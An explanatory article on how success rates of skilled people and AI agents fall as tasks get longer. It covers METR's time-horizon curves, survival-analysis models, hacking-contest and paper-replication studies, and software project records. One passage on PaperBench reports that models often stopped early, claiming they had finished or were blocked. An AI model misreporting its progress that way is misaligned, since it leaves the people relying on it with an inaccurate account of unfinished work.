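# How human and AI-agent success rates decline as tasks get longer

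## What does it mean for success to decline with task length?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can run commands, read the results and keep working until it submits an answer. Both agents and people complete short software and research tasks more often than long ones. Researchers draw this pattern as a success curve, which plots the probability of completing a task against the task's length. Much of the argument about what agents will soon be able to do depends on how steeply that curve falls. If an agent runs the same risk of failure in each further hour of work, it will almost never finish a project of several weeks unless that risk is tiny. If the hourly risk shrinks as tasks get longer, the same agent has a fair chance. Researchers can compare agents with skilled people attempting the same tasks, though people may fail for reasons that do not apply to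 machines.

OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents in October 2026 completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. The agents improved at both lengths, but their success rate was lower on the longer tasks in both months.

### How METR turns attempts into a curve

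The best-known method for measuring the decline comes from METR, a non-profit research organisation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks whose outcome a program can check. Sixty-six, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, take a person one to thirty seconds. Ninety-seven take one minute to thirty hours and come mostly from HCAST, METR's collection of software, machine-learning and security tasks. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and a 56-minute task is to work out the rules for converting one data format into another and write a script that applies them. The remaining seven, from RE-Bench, are open-ended machine-learning problems that take eight hours each.

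For tasks of a minute or more, METR had skilled professionals, whom it calls baseliners, work in the same computing environment as the agents. The human time of a task, t, is the geometric mean of the completion times of successful attempts (the average of their logarithms, converted back into minutes), or an expert's estimate where too few people succeeded. Excluding failed attempts tends to make long tasks look shorter than they are.

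The agents then attempt the same tasks. In the 2025 study, each agent made about eight attempts at each task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each agent now makes six, with a limit on time and on tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt. Some tasks have only a right and a wrong answer. Others yield a score, which METR converts to a success or a failure using a pass mark that represents human performance. On HCAST, the pass mark is the target that the baseliners aimed for, and on RE-Bench it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

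Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes, to each agent's results:

p(t) = σ(β · (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a human time t, and the fitting procedure chooses the h and β that best match the agent's record. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. β sets how fast success falls around that point. Since the formula uses logarithms, the step from 10 to 20 minutes counts the same as the step from 10 to 20 hours. Kwa and colleagues also give each task in a family of n similar ones a weight of 1/√n, so that a dozen variants of one puzzle do not dominate the fit.

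The approach borrows from item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate question difficulty and student ability from the same set of answers. METR instead fixes each task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of the time a human takes, and estimates only the agent's parameters.

In January 2026, METR published TH1.1, a 228-task successor to its original suite, TH1.0, and put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in early 2025, at 60 minutes. This is the task length at which the model's fitted curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where the same curve crosses 80%. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, so an agent of typical steepness with a 60-minute horizon would reach 80% at about 12 minutes. The slope β follows from these two points. The formula gives the odds of success as (h/t)^β, where h is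 the 50% horizon and t is the task length. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so 5^β = 4 and β is about 0.86. The same agent would then complete a four-hour task about 23% of the time.

These numbers are less certain than they look. METR's 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, obtained by randomly resampling tasks and attempts, runs from 32 to 106 minutes. An agent's horizon also depends on the set of tasks, which keeps changing. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, went from 138 minutes on TH1.0 to 214 on TH1.1, and METR attributes such shifts mainly to the changed tasks and random noise. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting, so its later figures differ somewhat from those of January. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on 20 November. It adds much longer and more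 open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

At its 50% horizon, an agent succeeds consistently or fails consistently on most individual tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the TH1.1 results of 26 AI systems and found the same pattern. If each attempt succeeded independently with the probability the curve gives, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%.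 Whether a given agent can do a task therefore depends on something about the task besides its length.

Nguyen and Fithian also tested METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. When they allowed the relationship to curve, difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost linearly elsewhere. They estimate that increasing an agent's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their more flexible curves predicted tasks outside the fitting data better than METR's, mainly for agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest agents, the flexible and straight-line curves nearly coincide, so the plain logistic formula remains a reasonable summary for those agents.

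### Borrowing from survival analysis

Several analysts have applied survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients live or machines run, to task length. Its basic quantity is the survival probability S(t), the chance that an event such as death or breakdown has not happened by time t. For tasks, the event is an unrecoverable mistake, t is the length of the task, and S(t) is the success curve. On this view, an agent completes a two-hour task if it gets through two hours' worth of work without such a mistake. This is an assumption, because METR's curves are based on whether each attempt succeeded, not on when the failed attempts went wrong.

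The hazard, λ(t), is the risk of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far:

λ(t) = −d ln S(t) / dt

A hazard of 0.1 per hour means that, of the attempts still on track, roughly one in ten will go wrong over the next hour. The simplest possibility is that this risk never changes. A constant hazard produces the exponential curve:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the law of radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon h as the half-life, so each additional h of task length halves the chance of success. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of completing it. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, so this rule predicts about 21% for four-to-eight-hour tasks, where the company estimated 35%. This comparison is weak evidence, because the time bands are wide, the human hours are estimates, and success varies greatly with the kind of work. The same agents succeeded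 at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. A different mix of work in the two bands could account for the gap between the predicted 21% and the estimated 35%.

The Weibull curve relaxes the assumption with one extra number, the curve shape κ:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

When κ = 1, this is the exponential again. When κ is below 1, the hazard falls as tasks get longer, so success declines more gently at long lengths than a half-life would predict. When κ is above 1, the hazard rises and the decline steepens. Much of the dispute about people and agents is over which values of κ fit each.

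The log-logistic curve is METR's own, written for an axis in ordinary minutes instead of logarithms:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

On METR's curve, doubling the length of a task divides the odds of success by 2^β, or about 1.8 when β is 0.86. At lengths well beyond the horizon, the hazard is close to β/t for any positive β, so it falls as t grows. (If β is above 1, the hazard rises at first and then falls; otherwise it falls from the start.) Anyone who fits this curve has therefore assumed that the hazard falls for very long tasks, and cannot cite the fitted curve as evidence that it does.

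The choice of curve matters more at some task lengths than at others. The table applies the formulas to an imaginary agent with a 60-minute horizon. The log-logistic and Weibull curves also pass through 80% success at 12 minutes. The exponential cannot, because its 60-minute half-life puts its 80% point at about 19 minutes.

| Human time of task | Log-logistic (β = 0.86) | Weibull (κ = 0.70) | Exponential |
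|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% | 80% | 87% |
| 30 minutes | 64% | 65% | 71% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 36% | 32% | 25% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 16% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 14% | 5% | 0.4% |

For tasks of up to an hour, the first two curves are within a percentage point of each other, too close to distinguish with any realistic number of attempts. At eight hours they differ almost threefold, and the exponential is close to zero. The evidence is also thinnest there. TH1.1 has 31 tasks with a human time of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

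All three curves compare different tasks. A fitted κ below 1 means that failure on eight-hour tasks is less common, relative to one-hour tasks, than a constant hazard implies. It does not imply that an agent seven hours into an eight-hour task is less at risk of failing than it was at the start. That depends on the within-task shape k, the same kind of parameter for a single task. Risk falls as work proceeds if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. κ and k can differ because a success curve averages over heterogeneity, meaning differences in difficulty between tasks or in ability between people. For example, GPT-5 almost always succeeds at some tasks and almost always fails at others of similar length.

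### Three meanings of "time"

MIT Technology Review reported that readers have often misread METR's plot because its measures are complicated. Much of the confusion comes from the word "time", which can mean the length of a task, how long a worker has spent on it, or how long the worker is allowed to spend.

Task length is the human time t on the horizontal axis of every success curve, and it is the same for every person or agent who attempts the task. Elapsed time is how long a particular person or agent has been working on it. The time limit is the most time the study allows for an attempt. Suppose a baseliner has spent three hours on a task with a human time of one hour, in a study that pays for up to eight hours. The task length is one hour, the elapsed time is three hours and the time limit is eight hours. If she stops there without succeeding, statisticians call the attempt censored,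 because it shows only that she would have needed more than three hours.

On RE-Bench, the distinction between a task's time limit and its length nearly disappears. Baseliners had a fixed limit of eight hours and instructions to score as high as they could, so Kwa and colleagues assigned those tasks a length of eight hours. On HCAST, baseliners worked towards a target score and earned bonuses for finishing sooner than others, and a task's length comes from how long the successful baseliners took.

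A time horizon measures how much human labour a task needs, not how long an agent runs. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions, often writing a program in one go and needing to look up fewer things. An agent with a two-hour horizon may therefore finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. A task that takes a person ten minutes still counts as a ten-minute task even if an agent spends all night on it.

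A series of short, independent tasks does not count as a long task. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could work on them in parallel. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new bug that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

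## How often do skilled people fail at software tasks lasting minutes to hours?

Skilled people failed in about half of their attempts at METR's longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues collected just over 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work. People succeeded in 286 of the 558 baselines on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, or 51%. On the 66 tasks that take less than a minute, they succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, or 95%.

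Different people produced the two figures. For the longer tasks, METR hired outside professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They averaged about five years of relevant experience, the software engineers had more, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. For the shortest tasks, METR used its own employees and a purpose-built web page, because its usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every recorded time. The shortest attempts make up only a couple of hours of the total, so the longer ones averaged about four and a half hours each, though the eight-hour RE-Bench sessions raise that average.

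The 51% success rate is uncertain because Kwa and colleagues also give a smaller total for the number of attempts. In their appendix, they attribute the same 286 successes to "approximately 460" attempts at HCAST tasks, which implies a success rate of 62%. They do not reconcile the two totals. The missing 98 or so attempts may be the RE-Bench sessions, which had no target score, so METR could have counted them as attempts without recording any as successes. In the main text, however, Kwa and colleagues attribute the 286 successes to both collections. The smaller total may also leave out attempts that METR rejected for other reasons, such as the use of forbidden AI tools, although the appendix presents it as a total. Depending on the count, the contractors failed in between 38% and 49% of their attempts.

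### How success falls with length

Because an average over all the longer tasks mixes jobs of a few minutes with jobs of a full day, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the people's results, as they had for the agents. They found a human 50% horizon of around an hour and a half. The essay *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* gives more detail on the fit, with a 50% crossing at 98 minutes, a slope of −0.38, and a success rate of 22% at 16 hours. These numbers are consistent if the slope applies to each doubling of task length, so that every doubling multiplies the odds of success by about 0.68. That corresponds to a β of about 0.55 in the log-logistic formula. On that reading, the contractors lost roughly a third of their odds with each doubling, while an agent with a β of 0.86 loses nearly half.

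The table shows what the fitted curve implies at other lengths.

| Human time of task | Human success on METR's fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 93% |
| 15 minutes | 74% |
| 1 hour | 57% |
| 2 hours | 47% |
| 4 hours | 38% |
| 8 hours | 30% |
| 16 hours | 22% |

The same curve reaches 80% success at about eight minutes. If it is accurate there, one attempt in five fails on a task that takes a successful professional only that long. The curve is a smooth fit, though, so observed success at any one length could be well above or below it. Kwa and colleagues do confirm the general decline, reporting that success on the longer tasks is often below 50%.

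The human curve is based on little data for the longest tasks. TH1.0 had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for six of them, a larger share than in TH1.1. People are also less likely to finish long tasks, and a task that almost nobody finishes may never get a measured time. A human curve that includes only tasks with measured times therefore leaves out some of the tasks on which people did worst. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of TH1.1 tasks as relying on an expert's estimate rather than a measured time, and in the original study the researchers supplied their own estimates for 21 HCAST tasks.

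Success rates on individual tasks are even harder to estimate. Nguyen and Fithian report that a task typically has about four human attempts. If contractors would complete a task half the time, four attempts will all fail one time in 16 and will produce at most one success about 31% of the time. Four attempts therefore cannot distinguish a task that people find hard from one on which they were unlucky. Kwa and colleagues considered estimating the relation between time and success for each task but decided that collecting enough baselines would be impractical. Their human curve is informative only because it pools many tasks.

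A horizon of an hour and a half is surprisingly short, given that METR paid its contractors for up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues expected a horizon near eight hours, reasoning that someone with x hours to spend should have a horizon of about x hours. On a two-hour task, a contractor could have spent four times as long as the typical successful person, yet the chance of success on the curve is 47%. Kwa and colleagues consider the measured horizon artificially low, mainly because they think the payment scheme led people to give up early, and they caution against comparing it directly with an agent's.

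### How METR's selection of tasks affects the numbers

The 95% success rate on tasks under a minute is partly due to how METR chose them. Its staff wrote 71 tasks, then dropped the five that more than one person had failed. People made four attempts at each multiple-choice task and three at each fill-in-the-blank task, so the dropped tasks account for 15 to 20 attempts, at least ten of them failures. Including those attempts would lower the success rate to between 88% and 91%. The rule is reasonable because a question that several competent people get wrong may be ambiguous or have a faulty answer, but it will also remove clear, difficult questions.

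The scoring was also generous because people could keep trying on fill-in-the-blank questions until they got the answer or chose to skip, though they had only one guess on multiple-choice questions. A person who typed two wrong answers and then the right one therefore counts as a success, with the extra seconds added to their time.

METR's rule for the longer tasks was weaker, requiring only that somebody had completed each task at least once, to show that the instructions made it possible. This excludes broken and impossible tasks, which freelance programmers meet in ordinary work, so it raises the human success rate compared with what the same people might achieve on unfiltered jobs. But METR's own staff made many of these confirming attempts, and others took place under different conditions, so Kwa and colleagues left them out of the human results. If four contractors failed a task and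 one staff member completed it, the record would gain four failures and no success. Leaving out these attempts lowers the measured success rate, and the published totals are not enough to estimate which effect is larger.

### Other measurements of software and security work

METR also gave contractors five real issues from one of its own code repositories. The repository's maintainers graded each solution as they would a colleague's, from 0 for a fix that needed fundamental rework to 1 for one they would accept as it stood. Kwa and colleagues list the human results for two of the issues. On the easier one, a maintainer took 5 minutes and a contractor took 81, and both scored 1. On the harder one, a maintainer took 20 minutes and scored 1, while a contractor took 113 minutes and scored 0.25, the grade for a fix that needs minor changes before acceptance. Two contractor attempts are too few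 to estimate how often people fail, but an automatic check that returns only pass or fail could easily give the second contractor's nearly finished fix the same zero as a blank submission.

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals look for security flaws in a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. They paid each a flat $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. The results are hard to express as a success rate, but nobody failed in the sense that all ten found at least one critical flaw, meaning one that gave them control of a system or an administrator's access.

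Counting flaws instead of people gives a very different result. Together, the ten professionals found 49 distinct, valid flaws, but no individual found more than 13 and some found only three. The average was about seven, or one in seven of the group's total. Most participants found the same two flaws, while most of the others were found by only one or two people. The network probably had further flaws that all ten missed, which would make the true share lower. Nobody had time to search 8,000 machines thoroughly, so missing a flaw is less of a failure than not finishing a programming task. Only two of the professionals' 71 submitted findings were invalid. By comparison, two runs of the researchers' own AI agent, ARTEMIS, submitted 11 findings each, of which nine and six were valid. Time spent actively typing did not predict which professionals did well.

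Researchers have also estimated time horizons for hacking, which requires human completion times but not human failure rates. In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) relied heavily on "first blood" times from hacking contests, the time the fastest competitor took to solve each problem. Peters acknowledges that these times are shorter than a typical expert's. They also don't show how many others tried and gave up. In a later post, *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) adds that the human time estimates relied heavily on AI assistance instead of professional baselines.

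Lyptus Research, an AI safety research group, has since done a larger study with ten professional security experts and 291 tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the best agents of early 2026 completed half of the tasks that take an expert about three hours. The Decoder gives no success rate for the experts. Attempting every task just once would have required about 29 tasks per expert, so it's unlikely that several people tried the same long task very often. A study of that size can provide rough lengths for many tasks, but it would be hard to use it to estimate how often professionals fail at them.

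Hacking contests have far more participants. In a capture-the-flag contest, teams find and exploit a weakness in each challenge to reach a hidden string of text. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) covers two contests from March 2025 in which AI agents competed alongside people. In the smaller one, teams had 48 hours for 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Of the 403 teams that registered, 152 human teams, or about 38%, solved at least one challenge. The larger contest, Cyber Apocalypse, ran from 21 to 26 March and had 62 challenges. Of its 8,129 human teams, 3,994, or about 49%, solved at least one.

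These shares are poor estimates of skilled people's success, because anyone could enter and a team that registered but never opened a challenge counts the same as one that worked for days and solved nothing. Teams that solved at least one challenge are a better group to look at, and the AI agents' places on the leaderboard roughly show how those teams did. In Cyber Apocalypse, an agent that solved 20 challenges finished 859th, and one that solved five finished 2,496th. If the ranking broadly follows the number of challenges solved, the middle team among the 3,994 that solved at least one challenge solved between five and 20 of the 62 (8% to 32%).

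Some of the fastest human teams in the smaller contest attributed their speed to long experience as professional players who already knew the standard techniques. The low share does not contradict METR's 51%, because ability varies much more in an open contest than among METR's contractors, and the challenges are puzzles. Petrov and Volkov estimated how long each challenge takes a person using the method of the organiser, Hack The Box, which times the median participant from first opening a challenge to submitting the answer. Teams that never submitted a correct answer have no such time, so the measure of length is based on successful attempts, as it is at METR.

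*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), a RAND study commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute, examined how much AI helps people who are below expert level in hacking. In a related summary, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, RAND reports that the harder capture-the-flag challenges were very difficult for both novices and technically trained participants, some of whom had a background in security. Participants had eight hours and could consult the best chatbots of August 2025. RAND adds that people with no security expertise can now solve all of these challenges by using AI agents.

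## How often do people fail at research tasks and at projects of days to months?

METR has little data on people doing tasks longer than about eight hours, so evidence on longer work has to come from other sources. Machine-learning researchers have tried to reproduce published papers, which can take days or months, and companies and governments have kept records of how their software projects turned out. Most of these people produced something, so whether they failed depends on the standard used to judge the result, and those standards vary widely.

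### RE-Bench and its pass mark

The seven RE-Bench tasks already have this problem, because none has a natural finishing point and a person can always do somewhat better with another hour. In one, the worker receives a script that fine-tunes a language model and has to make the script run as fast as possible without changing its behaviour. In another, the worker has to restore as much performance as possible to a small model whose internal word table is scrambled. A third is to turn GPT-2, a small early language model, into a good chatbot, scored by how often another AI model judges its answers better than those of two reference chatbots.

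METR's pass mark is the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours, so some of them must fail unless they all score the same. Suppose five engineers score 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.7. The average is 0.7, so four of the five fail, though all of them may have done competent work. With one very poor score and four good ones, four of the five would pass. If everyone's score rose by the same amount, the pass mark would rise too, and the failure rate wouldn't change. A human failure rate on RE-Bench therefore reflects how the scores are spread and can't be used to judge whether the tasks are too hard for skilled people.

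The rule makes more sense for agents, since an agent that passes has matched an average expert's day of work. But what counts as average depends on the scoring. On the two tasks about speed, the score is the logarithm of the running time, so if two people got a script down to one minute and four minutes, the pass mark would be two minutes. People could also use AI tools on RE-Bench, but not on METR's other long tasks. Kwa and colleagues say this may have raised the human scores, which would make it harder for an agent to pass.

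### Replicating a paper

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed people for longer. In this OpenAI benchmark, agents replicate 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference, writing all the code from scratch. One of each paper's original authors helped write its marking scheme, and the 20 schemes contain 8,316 requirements in total. A language model judges whether a submission meets each requirement, and the score is the weighted share met. On submissions that people had graded by hand, the automatic judge was right about 83% of the time.

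The human baseline came from eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. Together they made three attempts at each of four papers, and they were assigned the papers they felt most confident about. They worked part-time within a four-week window and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After the first week, only the best attempt at each paper continued.

One of the four attempts ended at 24 hours. On the other three papers, the best attempts scored an average of 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024. The 48 hours include time when experiments ran unattended, so participants worked for less than that. A typical PhD student would probably score below 41.4%, because that average uses only the best of three people on each paper, and the papers suited them.

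The scores are also not success rates, because whether an attempt succeeds depends on the pass mark. If success required a complete replication, at most one of the three papers could have passed, given the human average of 41.4%, and probably none did. With a pass mark of 40%, the average person would pass and the average o1 run would fail, while both would pass at 25%. A score of 100% is not a realistic standard for people either. Starace and colleagues do not expect even the original authors' code to earn full marks, because they often found it incomplete or faulty.

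The researchers graded o1's work after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours, and the participants' work at various points in their recorded hours. o1 was ahead early on, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour. People started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, but were ahead after 24 hours. Starace and colleagues note that this matches the 2024 RE-Bench result, where agents also beat people at first but fell behind as both had more time.

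These curves follow elapsed time, not task length, so an agent that stops improving after an hour might still complete an eight-hour task if it does most of the work in that hour. The plateau also depended on how the agent was run. In the standard set-up, most models often stopped early, claiming that they had finished or had met a problem they could not solve. Removing the option to stop and prompting the models to work piece by piece raised o1's average score over all 20 papers from 13.2% to 24.4%, but lowered that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, from 21.0% to 16.1%. Extending o1's limit from 12 hours to 36 raised its score only to 26.0%, so lack of time was not its main constraint.

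The finding that people overtake AI after 24 hours applies to the models of late 2024. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) describes a newer agent, AiScientist. On one PaperBench paper, about a method for approximating probability distributions, it scored 57% and 61% in two set-ups, while the strongest comparable agents scored 48% and 51%. One paper is too little to compare with the human average, which comes from three, but these scores are far above anything the 2025 agents averaged. People may well have lost the lead they held over o1. Some of the improvement could also come from models having memorized the original code, which is online for almost all of the papers. Starace and colleagues thought this was unlikely to have helped the models of early 2025, but warned that it might help later ones.

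### Reproducing published results over months

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, reports a much larger set of attempts by a single researcher. He tried to implement the methods of 255 papers, published between 1984 and 2017, without using the original authors' code. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. If a paper claimed its method was hundreds of times faster, getting within the same order of magnitude was enough. He reproduced 162 of the papers (63.5%) and failed on the other 93.

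Raff's success rate on work that often lasted months is higher than the 57% that METR's fitted curve gives for its contractors on a one-hour task, but he worked under very different conditions. He chose papers that interested him, many of them for a software library he was building, and some described well-known algorithms for which he could find lecture notes. He had no deadline, and one reproduction took him four and a half years, on and off. He also excluded any paper whose published code he had looked at before succeeding. If he sometimes looked because he was stuck, that rule removed likely failures and raised his measured success rate.

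Many of his failures seem to have come from problems in the papers. He did not record a reason for each failure, but recalls unclear notation, missing steps and unstated settings as the main causes, and says he rarely suspected that a paper's results were false. He sent authors questions about 50 of the papers, and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied and one of the other 24. Those 50 were probably among the harder papers, because he reproduced 46% of them and 68% of the rest. Unlike with METR's tasks, there is no guarantee that anyone has reproduced a published paper from its instructions alone.

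His strongest predictor of success was readability, which he measured by how many times he had to read a paper before he had an implementation that needed only debugging. He reproduced every paper that took one reading. This measure is partly circular, since needing six readings already means he was struggling with the paper. The year he first tried a paper made no detectable difference, so there is no sign that he improved with practice.

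#### How long the work took

Raff (2020), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, examined how long the same papers had taken to reproduce. Using his reference manager and code history, he could recover start and end dates for 90 of the 162 successes. The median was 53.5 days and the mean 218.8 days, so a minority of papers took much longer than the rest. These are calendar days that include other jobs, holidays and parallel projects, and the number of hours worked is unknown.

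Raff then applied survival analysis, but with success as the event. His hazard is the chance that he reproduces a paper in the next moment, given that he has not done so yet, so a high hazard is good news. He treated the 93 failures as censored attempts. The model he used, a Cox proportional hazards model, has the form:

λ(t | x) = λ₀(t) · exp(β · x)

Here x stands for the features of a paper, such as its readability or number of equations, and β for how much each feature matters. All papers share the baseline λ₀(t), which can rise or fall over time in any way. The features multiply this baseline by a fixed factor, about 4.5 for excellent readability, 2.7 for good and 0.27 for poor. Raff reads the 4.5 as making reproduction 4.5 times faster. But the factor applies to the chance of success at each moment, not to the total time, so his reading is exact only if the chance of success per day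 stays constant as the work continues.

For most features, the data fitted the assumption of a fixed factor. Given two papers, the model correctly predicted which one Raff would reproduce sooner about 73% of the time, and a more flexible version did so 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The analysis also distinguished factors that slow the work from factors that stop it. For example, the number of graphs in a paper had no significant relation to whether he succeeded, but papers with many graphs took somewhat longer.

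The model cannot be used to work out whether people become more or less likely to succeed as they spend longer on a paper, because a Cox model estimates the effects of features without estimating how the baseline chance of success changes over time. Raff also had no record of how long he spent on his failures. He assigned each of them 218.8 days, the average for successful papers, reasoning that he had probably spent at least that long on papers he never managed to reproduce. The conclusions about features were similar when he used 53.5 days instead, but a curve of success against time would depend heavily on which number he picked.

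Other reproduction attempts had similar or lower success rates. Raff cites Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, who tried to reproduce 18 recommendation algorithms and succeeded with 7, using what they considered reasonable effort. *CORE-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that reproduce results from published code, examines reports that researchers submitted to the 2022 Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. The original code and data were both available for 28 of the reports. Of these, 18 (64%) fully reproduced the paper and 10 did so only partly. The 64% almost equals Raff's figure, but only by coincidence, because the standards differed. Raff worked without the original code and required 75% of a paper's claims to hold, while a full reproduction in the challenge required all the main claims to hold. The challenge also has no record of people who gave up without submitting a report.

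### Software projects of months to years

The most quoted failure rates for software projects come from the Standish Group, an American research firm. Standish called a project successful if it finished on time and on budget with every feature in the original specification, and "challenged" if it ended in a working system but ran late, cost more than planned and delivered fewer features. In 1994 it reported that 16% of projects succeeded, 53% were challenged and 31% failed. By 2004 the share of successes had risen to 29%.

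Eveleens (2009), in *The rise and fall of the Chaos report figures*, a talk named after Standish's Chaos reports, showed how little these numbers reveal about the quality of the work. Success on this definition means that the final cost, time and features were no worse than the first forecast, so an organisation can raise its success rate by making more pessimistic forecasts. Eveleens applied the rule to the records of three organisations:

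| Records | Typical error of forecasts | Success rate on Standish's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 867 projects, forecasts of cost | 233% | 67% |
| 140 projects, forecasts of cost | 12% | 59% |
| 121 projects, forecasts of duration | 21% | 5.8% |

The first organisation judged its managers by whether they stayed within budget, so they added large safety margins. It had the highest success rate and by far the worst forecasts. The second organisation forecast its costs well but overshot nearly as often as it undershot, and its success rate dropped to 35% once the rule also covered features. The third habitually underestimated how long its projects would take. The later journal article, *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010), covers 1,211 projects and concludes that averages across organisations with unknown biases are meaningless.

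Standish has also published results by project size. *CHAOS Report 2015* (2015) gives the following shares:

| Project size | Successful | Challenged | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 61% | 32% | 7% |
| Moderate | 24% | 64% | 12% |
| Medium | 12% | 62% | 26% |
| Large | 11% | 59% | 30% |
| Grand | 6% | 51% | 43% |

The decline looks steeper than anything METR found in people, but Eveleens's objection applies here too. If organisations forecast more optimistically for large projects, perhaps to get them approved, those projects will miss their targets more often even when the teams work just as well. The 2015 edition, which covers 50,000 projects, also judges success on additional factors, according to InfoQ's *Standish Group 2015 Chaos Report*, so its rates do not continue the series that began in 1994.

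British records from the 2000s show a similar but more gradual decline in success. Among IT projects led by 412 experienced project managers, about two-thirds came close to or beat their targets for budget, schedule and scope, and organisations abandoned 9%. The risk of falling well short was about 25% for projects of up to 24 person-months of work, 50% for those of 500 to 1,000, and 75% for those of 1,000 to 2,400. None of the projects above 2,400 person-months succeeded. Total effort predicted trouble better than budget, calendar time or team size. Even the smallest projects had a risk of about a quarter, so part of the risk seems unrelated to length.

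Projects also fail to different degrees. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) compared the budgets and results of 1,471 IT projects, mostly at American public agencies, that cost $167 million on average. The average cost overrun was 27%, but about one project in six overran its budget by 200% on average and its schedule by almost 70%. If the 27% and 200% figures are both simple averages, these projects alone add 33 percentage points to the average overrun, and the other five-sixths must have come in about 8% under budget on average.

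*Overspend?* (2013), an analysis of public-sector IT projects, finds a similar split. The typical project met its budget and took 24% longer than planned. About 18% of projects went out of control, and a typical one of these cost 130% more and took 41% longer than planned. Another group, "starved" projects, spent 75% less than their budgets and would count as the greatest successes if judged on cost alone.

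### Why project records cannot extend a benchmark curve

Extending METR's human curve to a month of work gives a success rate of about 7%, yet three-quarters of the British projects of up to two person-years ended close to their targets. Both figures can be right because they measure different things.

METR and project records measure length differently. METR can measure human time because several people attempt the same task. Normally only one team attempts a project, so nobody knows how long another competent team would have needed. Records instead use budgets, calendar time or effort, all of which can change when a project runs into trouble. A project that should have taken 20 person-months but went wrong and took 40 will appear in a record of actual effort as a project of 40 person-months. Large projects will then look riskier than they are, since some are large only because they went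 badly.

METR's contractors worked alone on fixed problems, and a program checked their answers. A project team has colleagues, testers and customers who may notice a mistake while there is still time to fix it, so an error that would ruin a benchmark attempt might delay a team by a week. However, the British projects changed their targets for schedule, budget or scope about eight times on average, and half of them had a change of manager. Projects with no change of manager or sponsor had a 22% risk of underperforming, compared with over 50% for those with two or more changes. Extra feedback should raise the success rate and shifting goals should lower it, but we can't tell from these records which effect is larger.

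The definitions of failure differ even more. A METR contractor who takes three times as long as everyone else to reach the target score still succeeds, while a project that takes three times as long as planned fails. If the Standish table counted every project that ended in a working system as a success, the success rate for the largest projects would be 57% instead of 6%, and the rate for small projects would be 93%, assuming "challenged" meant the same in 2015 as in 1994. Success would still decline with size, but much less steeply.

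The people also differ with project size. The British projects that beat their targets for budget and scope were, on average, larger than those that only met them, possibly because organisations give their biggest budgets to their best managers. METR's contractors also differ in ability, but several of them attempt the same task. When each project has only one team, we can't tell from the records how much of the result is due to the project's difficulty and how much to the team's ability.

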